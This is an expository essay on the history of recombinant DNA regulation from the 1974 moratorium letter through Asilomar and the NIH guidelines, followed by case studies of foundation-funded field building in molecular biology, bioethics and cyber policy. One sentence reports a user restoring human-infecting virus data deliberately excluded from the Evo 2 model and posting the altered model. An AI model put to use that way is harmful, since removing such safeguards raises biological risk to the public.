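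In July 1974 the committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in *Science*. The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself. The committee advised scientists to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. It also proposed an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, to set up an advisory committee. The signatories admitted that they had few data and were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

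Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the pause. The NIH created the advisory committee in October, less than three months after the letter appeared. Eminent scientists had asked for this specific body, so its creation is unusually direct evidence that elite endorsement can work. Hermann Muller's warning about chemical mutagens had achieved little, perhaps because he wanted officials to act on other people's products, whereas Berg's group could begin by stopping its own experiments.

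### Asilomar, February 1975

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center, on the California coast. About 150 people attended. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) lists 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 reporters and four lawyers among them. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes three working groups that had assessed the hazards of plasmids, animal viruses and DNA from more complex organisms.

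The organisers kept the agenda narrow. They left out biological weapons, which many people thought a recent treaty had dealt with, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025). They also left out the ethics of altering human genes. The participants had to decide whether the pause should end and, if so, how to do the work safely.

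The scientists at Asilomar disagreed about how large the risks were, and some thought the organisers were exaggerating them. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that they could be sued if someone got hurt. The next day, most accepted a plan that did not require them to agree about the risks. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the plan's main principle, that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Scientists would start with strict precautions and change them as they learned more. They could resume most experiments, but would still put off those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, those using toxin genes, and those growing more than ten litres of culture that could make harmful products.

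The meeting also popularised biological containment, which means using bacteria and plasmids that can barely survive outside a laboratory. Microbiologists already knew how to contain germs with cabinets, filters and airlocks, but all of these can fail if someone makes a mistake. Biological containment still gives protection after a bacterium escapes, because the bacterium dies outside the laboratory.

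### Matching containment to risk

The NIH advisory committee first met the day after Asilomar, then spent most of the year arguing over details. When it produced draft guidelines in July 1975, many scientists wrote in to criticise them, most for being too lax. In December the committee compared three versions and voted on them item by item. Its members wrote that without data the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but not known. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, held a public meeting on the draft and then issued the final guidelines on 23 June 1976.

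The guidelines set four levels of physical containment:

- P1 is an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, with standard careful practice.
- P2 adds safety cabinets for some operations, along with other equipment and precautions.
- P3 adds an inward flow of air through the whole laboratory, as if it were a giant fume hood.
- P4 confines all experiments to airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through built-in gloves, with further barriers around them.

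There were also three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which does not normally settle in the gut. EK2 meant a weakened form, such as one that needed nutrients rarely found in nature and died in sunlight or bile. For EK3, scientists had to confirm the weakness in both animal and laboratory tests.

Suppose a researcher wanted to cut up DNA from an adult monkey and copy random pieces of it in *E. coli*. Nobody would know in advance what each piece contained. Because monkeys are closely related to humans, their DNA seemed more likely than a plant's to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The NIH therefore required either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria, so the researcher could compensate for a less secure laboratory by using a safer microbe. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health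 (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) notes that nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval by January 1977, so in practice researchers had little choice. If the researcher then isolated one piece and showed that it contained no harmful genes, the NIH could allow further work on it at P2 with EK1. Random pieces of DNA from most plants needed only P2 and EK1 to begin with.

NIH officials had some reason to think that escaped bacteria would die out. Foreign genes usually burden their host, so modified bacteria should grow more slowly than natural ones. The NIH calculated that if modified bacteria made up 90 percent of a population but grew 10 percent more slowly than their natural competitors, they would fall to one in a million after 207 generations. If bacteria divide about once an hour, that takes a little over a week. The main exception was a gene that helps its host, such as one for antibiotic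 resistance in a place where people use the antibiotic.

Each university had to set up its own biohazards committee, later called an institutional biosafety committee, to certify laboratories and staff. The scientists who reviewed grant applications checked separately, and the NIH could withhold money from anyone who did not comply. Fredrickson preferred this arrangement to a law because the NIH could revise guidelines quickly. But the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency funding the research should not also regulate it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict the year before the guidelines took effect.

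The NIH kept both roles but gradually let in outsiders. The advisory committee had only scientists until 1976, when it added a professor of government and an ethicist. In 1978 it grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. That year, each university's committee also had to include at least two people from outside the university. Fredrickson had doubted that laypeople could follow the subject, but later concluded that their presence had calmed the politics.

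### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. After a local newspaper ran the story, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a long-standing enemy of the university, called a public hearing, which took place on 23 June 1976, the day Fredrickson released the guidelines in Washington. According to Cambridge Day (2026), residents picketed with signs that read "No Recombination Without Representation". Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write rules for companies, said many people took the scientists' voluntary pause as an admission of guilt.

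In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion* in the activist magazine Science for the People. It later extended the moratorium by about three months. Meanwhile, it appointed a board of residents who knew nothing about recombinant DNA, including a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The board then unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH's rules, with a few additions.

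The council voted 9–0 on 7 February 1977 to turn most of these recommendations into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required every P3 experiment to use at least EK2 bacteria, and required laboratories to try to monitor whether the bacteria survived in their workers' intestines. The city set up its own biohazards committee and could fine violators $200 a day. The ordinance also banned any experiment that the NIH considered more hazardous than P3 work with EK2 bacteria, including the monkey experiment. Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws.

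The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, and in 1977 a committee of federal agencies asked Congress to extend them to industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year and heard more than 100 witnesses. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), describes proposals ranging from licensing laboratories to a complete moratorium until someone had assessed the risks. Harvard, tired of friction with Cambridge, pressed for federal control of safety standards. Two bills cleared committee, but neither reached a floor vote. Some members wanted strong penalties, while others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Most companies eventually followed the guidelines voluntarily.

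### Relaxing the rules

In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Revising the guidelines took another year and a half. Fredrickson, a former regulator, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that someone marked the end of the struggle with a hoax telegram, supposedly from the Vatican, announcing in Latin that there was a new recombinant regime.

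The December 1978 version of the NIH guidelines lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least dangerous. It also included a procedure for further changes, which the NIH then used about every three months. In July 1981 the NIH exempted most research with E. coli K-12, the host in about 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, proposed with Allan Campbell that the guidelines become a voluntary code. The advisory committee instead voted 17–3 in February 1982 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

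By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, and nobody had found any actual hazard. Reactor specialists in the 1960s had a far smaller safety record. No hazard was found even after the NIH relaxed the rules, which suggests that strict containment had not been what kept people safe. But not all of this evidence was available in 1978. The NIH did not publish its plan for risk experiments until April 1979, so the first large relaxation rested mainly on expert judgement and what microbiologists already knew about *E. coli*.

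### Companies and patents

The research was becoming a business at the same time. About three months after Cohen and Boyer signed the 1974 letter, Stanford applied for a patent on the gene-splicing method they had invented. In 1976, Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use the method. By 1978, Genentech's scientists and their partners had bacteria making human insulin. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who had defended the research to Cambridge residents, helped found a second company, Biogen, the same year.

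In June 1980, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that people could patent living organisms made in the laboratory. That October, Genentech sold shares to the public at $35, and the price briefly passed $80 on the first day. Stanford received its first patent on recombinant DNA methods in December, and the Food and Drug Administration approved insulin made with recombinant DNA in 1982. In 1977, members of Congress had held hearings on how to regulate the research, but by 1981 they were asking about the commercialisation of academic biology.

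In Suchman's terms, recombinant DNA research had gained pragmatic legitimacy, since patients, investors and universities now expected to benefit from it. The safety system probably helped. From 1980, companies could voluntarily register experiments with the NIH and get its approval for new bacterial strains without giving up their trade secrets. Sam Lipson, who chairs Cambridge's biosafety committee, told Cambridge Day that the city's rules were part of its appeal to Biogen, which opened a laboratory there in 1983. Lipson has an interest in that explanation, and Biogen had another reason to choose Cambridge, because Gilbert and many potential recruits already worked there. Still, the rules did not drive the industry away, and some 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city.

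### Biosafety becomes an occupation

Biosafety is the work of protecting people and the environment from accidental exposure to dangerous organisms. It predates recombinant DNA research. Safety staff at the US Army's biological weapons laboratories began holding regular conferences in 1955, and the NIH committee took many of its physical containment practices from laboratories that already handled dangerous germs. But *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that many of the scientists taking up recombinant DNA were biochemists, who had less experience with biological risks than microbiologists. These scientists needed training, and their universities needed people to inspect laboratories and advise the new committees.

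In 1984 the conference organisers formed the American Biological Safety Association, and the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control jointly published a manual with four biosafety levels, which laboratories around the world now use in some form. The association has since developed a registration based on education and experience, and a certification that also requires an examination. The NIH guidelines came to require a biological safety officer at any institution doing large-scale or high-containment work.

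Most of this professionalisation came after the rules and largely resulted from them. Safety officers gained authority over daily laboratory practice, but scientists and NIH officials had already decided which experiments were acceptable. Biosafety specialists also faced an unusual problem because the research that expanded their occupation turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared. They could survive the relaxation of the rules because laboratories still worked with germs known to be dangerous.

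### Biosecurity after the anthrax letters

Biosecurity deals with deliberate harm, such as the theft of a pathogen or its use as a weapon. The early recombinant DNA rules did little to address it. In June 1982 the NIH advisory committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to make weapons, reasoning that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered this.

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory. Biosafety rules are designed to help trained people like him, not to stop them. Within a year, Congress passed laws requiring laboratories to register stocks of certain pathogens and the FBI to vet the people with access to them. NIH spending on biodefence rose from about $50 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in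 2003, and in 2004 the government created an advisory board on research that could be misused.

The anthrax letters were a much clearer catalyst than any event in the history of biosafety. Money and rules followed within two years, though some of the rules were ready beforehand because a 1996 law had created a list of dangerous pathogens and controls on shipping them. The September 11 attacks had happened only a week before the first letters, however, so the anthrax was not the only cause.

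### The argument over Asilomar

Berg defended the Asilomar meeting in a 2008 essay in *Nature*, arguing that scientists won the public's trust because those with the most to gain from the research had pointed out its risks. He thought scientists working on other new technologies should do the same early, before companies came to dominate the work. The safety record supports Berg's view. The patent application complicates this history because it shows that commercial interests were present before the meeting.

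Critics mainly object to the question the organisers chose. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist, complained in 1975 that the meeting had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications, including the possibility of engineering humans. Inf'OGM (2025), a French group critical of genetically modified organisms, quotes his complaint. People were already discussing human genetic engineering. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the American and German debates, describes a 1973 medical magazine trying to reassure readers that it would bring new treatments and not a "Brave New World". Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge board, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the organisers had turned a broad public issue into a technical one that scientists could control.

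Susan Wright took the criticism further in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argued that the experts whose meetings led to looser rules had focused on whether modified K-12 could cause an epidemic and left lesser hazards unresolved, while universities and companies pressed for the change. In 2015, J. Benjamin Hurlbut objected more to how people remember Asilomar, as proof that scientists should decide which risks deserve attention and that the public and lawmakers should react afterwards.

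The narrow agenda can be defended on practical grounds, since 150 people could agree in four days on how to contain bacteria but were unlikely to agree on whether anyone should alter human genes. Excluding the public is harder to defend. In Cambridge, residents with no training learned enough in a few months to write rules the scientists could accept. The residents' conclusions were close to the NIH's, which suggests that the scientists had not simply written rules to suit themselves. But the council had asked the board only about public health, so the board did not take up Sinsheimer's question either. Biologists had to return to it in 2015, when Berg and Baltimore joined a call to hold off on using the new gene-editing method CRISPR to make heritable changes in humans.

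Asilomar has since become a symbol, and AI researchers held their own meeting there in 2017. In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents came for the fiftieth anniversary, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. This time they discussed biological weapons, releasing modified organisms into the environment and the use of AI in biology. Reporters had to register, and GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, complained about restrictions on what they could publish.

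The 2025 participants did not agree on a joint statement. Over the next three months they wrote 27 "entreaties", each endorsed by at least a tenth of those who had attended, so an entreaty could be published without majority support. One condemned biological weapons. Another proposed sorting biological data for AI models into levels of access, modelled on biosafety levels, but warned that this would not be enough by itself. Participants had discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers had deliberately left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had put the virus data back and posted the altered model online.

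## Fields built with foundation money

The Rockefeller Foundation spent millions of dollars on molecular biology decades before the field's researchers argued about recombinant DNA, and one of the foundation's officers named the field. Foundations later paid for much of the early work in bioethics and in cyber policy, which deals with how governments and companies should govern computer networks. All three fields grew, but it is hard to say how much of that growth the foundations caused.

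It is hard to measure a grant's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a foundation gives a new research centre $10 million, and the centre would otherwise have raised $6 million elsewhere. The grant has added only $4 million to the centre's budget. If the university also puts in $3 million because of the grant, the grant has added $7 million. The centre's accounts will show the $10 million and the $3 million, but nobody can look up the $6 million, because the donors who would have given it never had to decide whether to give.

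Economists can sometimes get round this by following applicants who were turned down. In a 2011 paper, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won NIH grants with those who narrowly missed them. They estimated that a standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, probably in part because many of the unsuccessful applicants found other money. Historians rarely have such a comparison group for a foundation that helped to start a field, so they have to rely on the order of events, the other sources of money at the time, and similar places where the foundation was absent.

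### Molecular biology

In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation put Warren Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, in charge of its natural sciences division. Weaver thought biology was ready for the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry, and the trustees agreed to concentrate the division's money there. Lily Kay's *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) puts the programme's spending in the United States at about $25 million between 1932 and 1959, or a little under $1 million a year.

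Much of the money went on instruments that few biologists could afford. Weaver supported Theodor Svedberg, who had invented the ultracentrifuge at Uppsala in Sweden. It spins a solution so fast that large molecules sink, and researchers can estimate a molecule's weight from how quickly it does so. Weaver also supported Arne Tiselius, who greatly improved electrophoresis at Uppsala, a method that separates proteins by how they move in an electric field. At Leeds he supported William Astbury, who studied wool and other fibres with X-ray diffraction, in which researchers work out how the atoms in a crystal or fibre are arranged from the way they scatter X-rays. Some of the money paid for people to change subjects. In 1937 a Rockefeller fellowship brought the German physicist Max Delbrück to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he began to study viruses that infect bacteria.

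Weaver used the term "molecular biology" in the foundation's annual report for 1938, when hardly anyone called themselves a molecular biologist. The people he supported worked in chemistry, physics and biology departments and did not yet think of themselves as one field. They became one in the 1950s, after James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. The *Journal of Molecular Biology* first appeared in 1959. By Kay's count, scientists who had received some support under Weaver won all but one of the Nobel Prizes for work on the molecular biology of the gene in the dozen years after 1953.

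That impressive record is weak evidence that the foundation made the field. Weaver looked for scientists with excellent reputations and supported so many leading laboratories that a future prizewinner was quite likely to have worked in one. Svedberg had won his Nobel Prize in 1926, before Weaver arrived.

Historians have argued about the foundation's role since the 1970s. Robert Kohler, in *Partners in Science* (1991), portrayed Weaver as an unusually active manager who toured laboratories and worked out projects with the scientists. Linus Pauling, a chemist at Caltech, is probably the best example of Weaver's influence. In the early 1930s Pauling was studying the structures of minerals and small molecules. Weaver told him that the foundation was more interested in biology, and Pauling took up haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In 1951 he and his colleagues described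 one of the basic shapes into which proteins fold.

Kay attributed more influence to the foundation than Kohler did, and was more critical of that influence. She argued that its leaders wanted a "science of man" that would help society control human behaviour, and that in their funding they favoured scientists who studied life at the level of molecules, above all proteins, over those who studied whole organisms. But she did not think the foundation had simply imposed this programme, since the leading scientists at Caltech shared much of its outlook.

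Pnina Abir-Am had already attacked the idea that the foundation created molecular biology, in a 1982 article in *Social Studies of Science*. She argued that Weaver's policy mostly moved instruments from the physical sciences into biology and rewarded people who were already powerful. In the 1930s the biochemist Joseph Needham and other scientists at Cambridge proposed an institute to study the physics and chemistry of how embryos take shape, but the foundation decided against it. Abir-Am thought the proposal was more original than much of what Weaver did support, and that the foundation later got credit for discoveries its policy had not aimed at. Other historians answered her in the same journal in 1984, and part of the disagreement was over what should count as molecular biology.

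The history of DNA partly supports Abir-Am. Most biochemists in the 1930s expected genes to be made of protein, and Weaver's programme did much for protein research. The first strong evidence that genes are made of DNA came in 1944 from Oswald Avery's group at the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research. The Rockefeller family had founded the institute, but it was not part of Weaver's programme. Watson and Crick worked in a Cambridge unit that the British government's Medical Research Council had set up in 1947. But the unit's head, Max Perutz, was living on a Rockefeller grant in 1939, when he was an unknown refugee working on haemoglobin, and Watson and Crick relied on X-ray methods that protein researchers had spent years improving.

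Without the foundation, much of this work would probably have started later or stayed smaller, because American university biologists could get very little federal money in the 1930s. The foundation mattered less after the Second World War, when the NIH and other agencies began to spend more than any foundation could, and some physicists, including Crick, were looking for a way into biology anyway. The foundation seems to have brought the field forward by some years and influenced which tools it used, but the field's most famous discovery came from a direction that Weaver had not planned.

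### Bioethics

Bioethics, the study of moral questions raised by medicine and biology, started with much less money. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, estimates that the field received $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

A large part of this money paid for two institutes. The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center, near New York, in 1969. It received substantial early funding from the Rockefeller Foundation, John D. Rockefeller III himself, another private donor and the federal National Endowment for the Humanities. The centre hired researchers, ran workshops, invited visiting scholars and started a journal, the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's most important. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University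 in Washington. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students, and was building a research library and editing an encyclopedia. The Kennedy Foundation then helped start teaching programmes in medical ethics at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin.

Until then, doctors had been the accepted authorities on medical ethics, which they mostly took to mean doing competent, professional work for the good of the patient. In the 1960s and 1970s they faced questions that this did not settle, such as who should get one of the few kidney dialysis machines, or when to turn off a ventilator. There were also scandals, such as the Tuskegee study, which the public learned of in 1972. US government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease.

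Many doctors saw such questions as a distraction from medicine. Theologians and philosophers took them up full-time and were ready when government commissions and courts began looking for experts in the 1970s. Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute was the main author of the Belmont Report. A federal commission issued the report in the late 1970s, and it became the basis of American rules on research with human subjects. Beauchamp also wrote a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, with James Childress.

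The textbook appeared just as medical schools began to want one. In a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required students to take a course in medical ethics, and 15 offered no teaching on the subject. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required a course in the first two years. Instructors had almost nothing written by doctors to assign, so a generation of medical students learned ethics in the terms of the bioethicists, who had taken over what Abbott calls a jurisdiction.

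The money clearly paid for the people and books that filled the gap, but it is harder to tell how much would have happened without the foundations. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, sociologists who studied the field for many years, wrote in *Observing Bioethics* (2008) that it would very likely have been "stillborn" without funding from federal agencies and private foundations. Because they considered both sources together, we cannot infer from their judgement what the foundations added to the government's money. Muehlhauser's impression from the histories is that the field would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, but he adds that it is hard to know.

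Robert Baker's *Before Bioethics* (2013) suggests that a gap in professional authority mattered at least as much as foundation money to the rise of American bioethics. Baker argues that from 1903 to the 1970s, the American Medical Association left doctors to interpret its ethical principles for themselves, and so gave up the authority to speak for the profession on hard cases. European doctors faced the same new machines and dilemmas, but their medical societies had kept that authority. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated with the legal authorities over euthanasia without giving bioethicists a major part. In Britain, the National Health Service quietly kept older patients off dialysis, and no bioethicists protested.

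The comparison suggests that a few million dollars probably could not have produced the same result in the Netherlands. But the United States had both a silent medical association and rich foundations willing to pay outsiders, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The US government also contributed later. According to Baker, only 4.3 percent of hospitals in a national survey published in 1983 had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set them up and printed a model law for doing so, and two years later the figure was 60 percent.

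The foundations' small investment probably mattered because it had trained experts and produced a textbook by the time officials, judges and deans went looking for them. Those experts also had little competition, because the American Medical Association had largely stayed out of the field. Muehlhauser similarly argues that the donors did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" in how much followed. It is unclear whether patients are better off. Many doctors resented the newcomers, who tended to be warier of new treatments than the doctors were.

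### Cyber policy

In 2013 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian foundation, began looking into cybersecurity. The US government and American companies were already spending heavily on technical computer security. The Defense Department alone reportedly planned to spend $23 billion on cybersecurity between 2014 and 2019. But few people outside government and industry worked on the policy questions, such as whether police should be able to read encrypted messages or who should govern the internet.

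*A Proposed Cyber Initiative* (Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer, 2014), a memo to Hewlett's board, reported that the experts could not agree on a name for their subject. Most could name only one or two people they would turn to for ideas. The memo requested $4 million a year for five years. Hewlett could not build the field alone on that budget, so the plan was to draw in other foundations by showing them that such grants could work. One risk the memo listed was that no other funders would be interested.

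The board agreed to the $20 million in March 2014. According to the Hewlett Foundation, it added $45 million that November for new cyber policy centres at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, which received $15 million each. By the time the initiative closed at the end of 2023, the total had reached $163.6 million, about eight times the original request. Of this, $157 million went out in 344 grants and the rest in contracts. From 2017 Hewlett gave larger and longer grants to fewer think tanks, with few restrictions on how they could spend the money. It also paid to train journalists and, near the end, gave between $5 million and $6 million each to four colleges and universities that mainly serve minority students.

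#### Two evaluations

Hewlett hired outside consultants to evaluate the results halfway through the original five years and again at the end. The earlier study, Camber Collective's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), is the more critical. The consultants interviewed more than 30 people in confidence, about half of whom were not Hewlett grantees. More than half of the interviewees had doubts about relying on universities, and every former policymaker among them had deep reservations about the usefulness of most academic writing on the subject. "The director of the FBI is not reading research papers," one said. Officials who needed advice called someone they already knew.

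At that point the three $15 million grants made up about 70 percent of the money Hewlett had approved, and Camber Collective found their results unclear. It was more impressed by a grant of at most about $500,000 to Harvard's Berkman Center. The centre held meetings of seven or eight hours with people from universities, companies, campaign groups and the intelligence agencies, who produced *Don't Panic*, an influential report on encryption. The comparison is not quite fair, because a short report can affect a debate within months, whereas a university centre that trains students needs years, and the centres funded by the $15 million grants were barely two years old. Even *Don't Panic* had trouble reaching conservatives, and several prominent people in the field had never heard of it.

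Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) is much more positive. The evaluators read Hewlett's internal memos, earlier evaluations and outside surveys of the field, used data Camber Collective had gathered from grantees, and interviewed Hewlett's staff and consultants, some grantees and other funders. They concluded that the field was stronger and better connected than in 2014 and that Hewlett had contributed significantly. Enrolment in cyber programmes at the funded universities had risen, other universities had started their own programmes, and journalists covered the subject more knowledgeably. Demand for graduates in cyber policy was still low. Interviewees expected the university centres to last, but the evaluators could not tell whether the think tanks would have enough money to survive Hewlett's departure.

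Hewlett commissioned and paid for this evaluation, and most of the people interviewed had either received its money or worked for it. Grantees know a lot about what a grant allowed them to do, but they are less able to judge how the field would have developed without it, and they have reason to be kind to a donor who might fund them again. Their answers may still be true, and some of them did criticise Hewlett, mostly for being late to address racial diversity. But the evaluators did not compare the funded universities with similar ones that Hewlett had passed over, which would have been more informative than further interviews.

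Enrolment figures can't show whether Hewlett's grants led other universities to start their new programmes. These universities may have been copying Berkeley and MIT, in which case Hewlett achieved more than its grants paid for directly. But if students and employers everywhere had become interested in hacking and surveillance, Berkeley and MIT might have started programmes without the grants.

#### The wave and the funder

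Public interest was already rising before the first grant. Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, and Garcia and colleagues told Hewlett's board that this offered an opportunity. Russian hackers broke into the Democratic Party's computers during the 2016 election, and that year an expert told Camber Collective that cyber policy was "clearly taking off". The Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* calls the initiative "indispensable" and says it both created a wave of interest and rode one. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much of each. Since neither the government nor companies were paying for much independent policy work, Hewlett's money probably had a large effect on the number of people doing it and a smaller effect on how much attention politicians gave the subject.

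Hewlett did less well at attracting other foundations, which had been one of its main aims. In 2016 grantees were already complaining that few new funders had appeared. One told the consultants that it was taking money from its other programmes and said, "We can't keep this up." In 2018 Hewlett was still the only big foundation working on the problem, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*, although some wealthy individuals had made large gifts to universities. By April 2021 Hewlett and two other donors were organising an open letter to persuade philanthropists to join them. CyberScoop reported that 30 organisations and individuals had signed it.

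Some of the people Informing Change interviewed thought Hewlett itself was partly to blame. They argued that other foundations might have joined if Hewlett had approached them early as partners, but that after seeing $45 million go to three universities, they may have decided they were not needed. Economists call this crowding out. The suspicion is reasonable, but the evaluators give no example of a foundation that stayed away for this reason. Before Hewlett made any grants, funders had told it that they found the subject dauntingly large and complicated, so they were already holding back, and a smaller first grant might not have changed their minds. Informing Change also thought it made sense for Hewlett to go first, because few foundations will take risks on work whose effects are so hard to measure.

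#### After Hewlett left

The evidence on how grantees have done since 2023 is patchy and comes mostly from organisations doing well enough to publish it. Berkeley's centre seems secure. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report* describes a Google pledge of more than $20 million for 20 clinics across the country, including Berkeley's, where students help charities and local governments defend their computers. Hewlett, whose gift had founded the centre, also topped up its reserves before leaving.

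Some of the think tanks that the evaluators had worried about have also survived. The CyberPeace Institute, one of four that Hewlett had chosen for its largest long-term support, was still publishing research on ransomware in October 2025 (CyberPeace Institute, 2025), though that is little evidence about its finances. More is known about the finances of another grantee, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that works on ransomware, school cybersecurity and the risk of nuclear war. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives revenue of $9.7 million and expenses of $5.7 million. About 96 percent of the revenue came from non-government grants, so the institute still depends on philanthropy, but it lists more than two dozen supporters.

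Hewlett is one of them, and several others are known for funding work on the dangers of AI. Coefficient Giving, one of these, paid for the institute's project on how AI companies can stop foreign governments from stealing their models. Berkeley's centre has had an AI programme since about 2018. These organisations have found new money partly by taking up a subject that donors now find more urgent. This is a sensible way to survive, and AI models do need protection from theft, but it is not quite the same as cyber policy attracting enough money on its own.

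Money for the rest of the field may still be short. In June 2026, Horan, Stoop and Feldhusen warned in *The Unspoken Guardians of the Internet* that non-profit groups that help keep the internet secure were underfunded. Common Good Cyber, which campaigns for more funding for such non-profits, commissioned the study, which focused more on groups that provide security services than on policy think tanks.

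In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a new initiative on the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, worth $100 million through 2031. Eli Sugarman, who had directed the Cyber Initiative, is leading its first phase. The field that Hewlett left in 2023 has therefore had less than three years to show that it could manage without its largest donor, and some of its organisations never had to operate without Hewlett's money.

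### Law and economics

Many donors to law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to judge legal rules, stood to gain if judges accepted its ideas. The University of Chicago's law school had taught the subject since the 1940s with help from a free-market foundation, the Volker Fund. Steven Teles recounts in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) that conservative donors then paid for law firms to fight their cases in court, with disappointing results. They had more success when they turned to promoting ideas. The John M. Olin Foundation, built on a fortune from chemicals and ammunition, funded programmes at Harvard, Yale, Stanford and other elite law schools, whose graduates were likely to become judges and professors. Henry Manne, a law professor, also ran short economics courses for federal judges with money from companies and foundations, and by 1990 about 40 percent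 of federal judges had attended. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu later found that judges ruled against regulatory agencies more often after taking the course. Muehlhauser observes of neoliberalism, the wider movement for free markets, that decades of investment in ideas may work less well when the ideas don't benefit rich donors. The same caution applies to law and economics, because a company that dislikes regulation has a financial reason to keep funding such courses, while Hewlett could drop cyber policy without losing money.

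### A study for a foundation with AI grants to make

Muehlhauser wrote the 2017 study as an employee of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that was planning its grants for research on the risks of advanced AI. He chose his cases partly because they resembled that field as it was in mid-2016, and partly because good histories of them existed. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly, then the other cases quickly, and he warns that his impressions of the others are even more likely to be wrong.

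His main conclusion is that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a young field, and that these often work. The methods for an academic subject include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, while those for a campaign include student clubs, local meetings and popular media. The bioethics donors and Hewlett used nearly all the academic methods. He also finds that fields differ enormously in who pays for them, how closely the donors direct the work, and how much of the growth comes from outside events. American environmentalism and the animal protection movement, for instance, grew mostly through gifts from many small donors, and much of what these movements campaigned for brought those donors no material benefit.

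It is hard to estimate how often foundations succeed in building fields. Muehlhauser found his cases in an almanac of American philanthropy, in Open Philanthropy's earlier work on the history of giving, which included a collection of philanthropic success stories, and through colleagues' suggestions. These sources are less likely to include foundations that paid for workshops and professorships in a subject that then failed to develop. He did include two fields that had grown very slowly, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, but he attributes their trouble largely to early publicity and quarrels with neighbouring scientists. Neither is a case of a foundation funding all the usual activities without result.

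## Computer security

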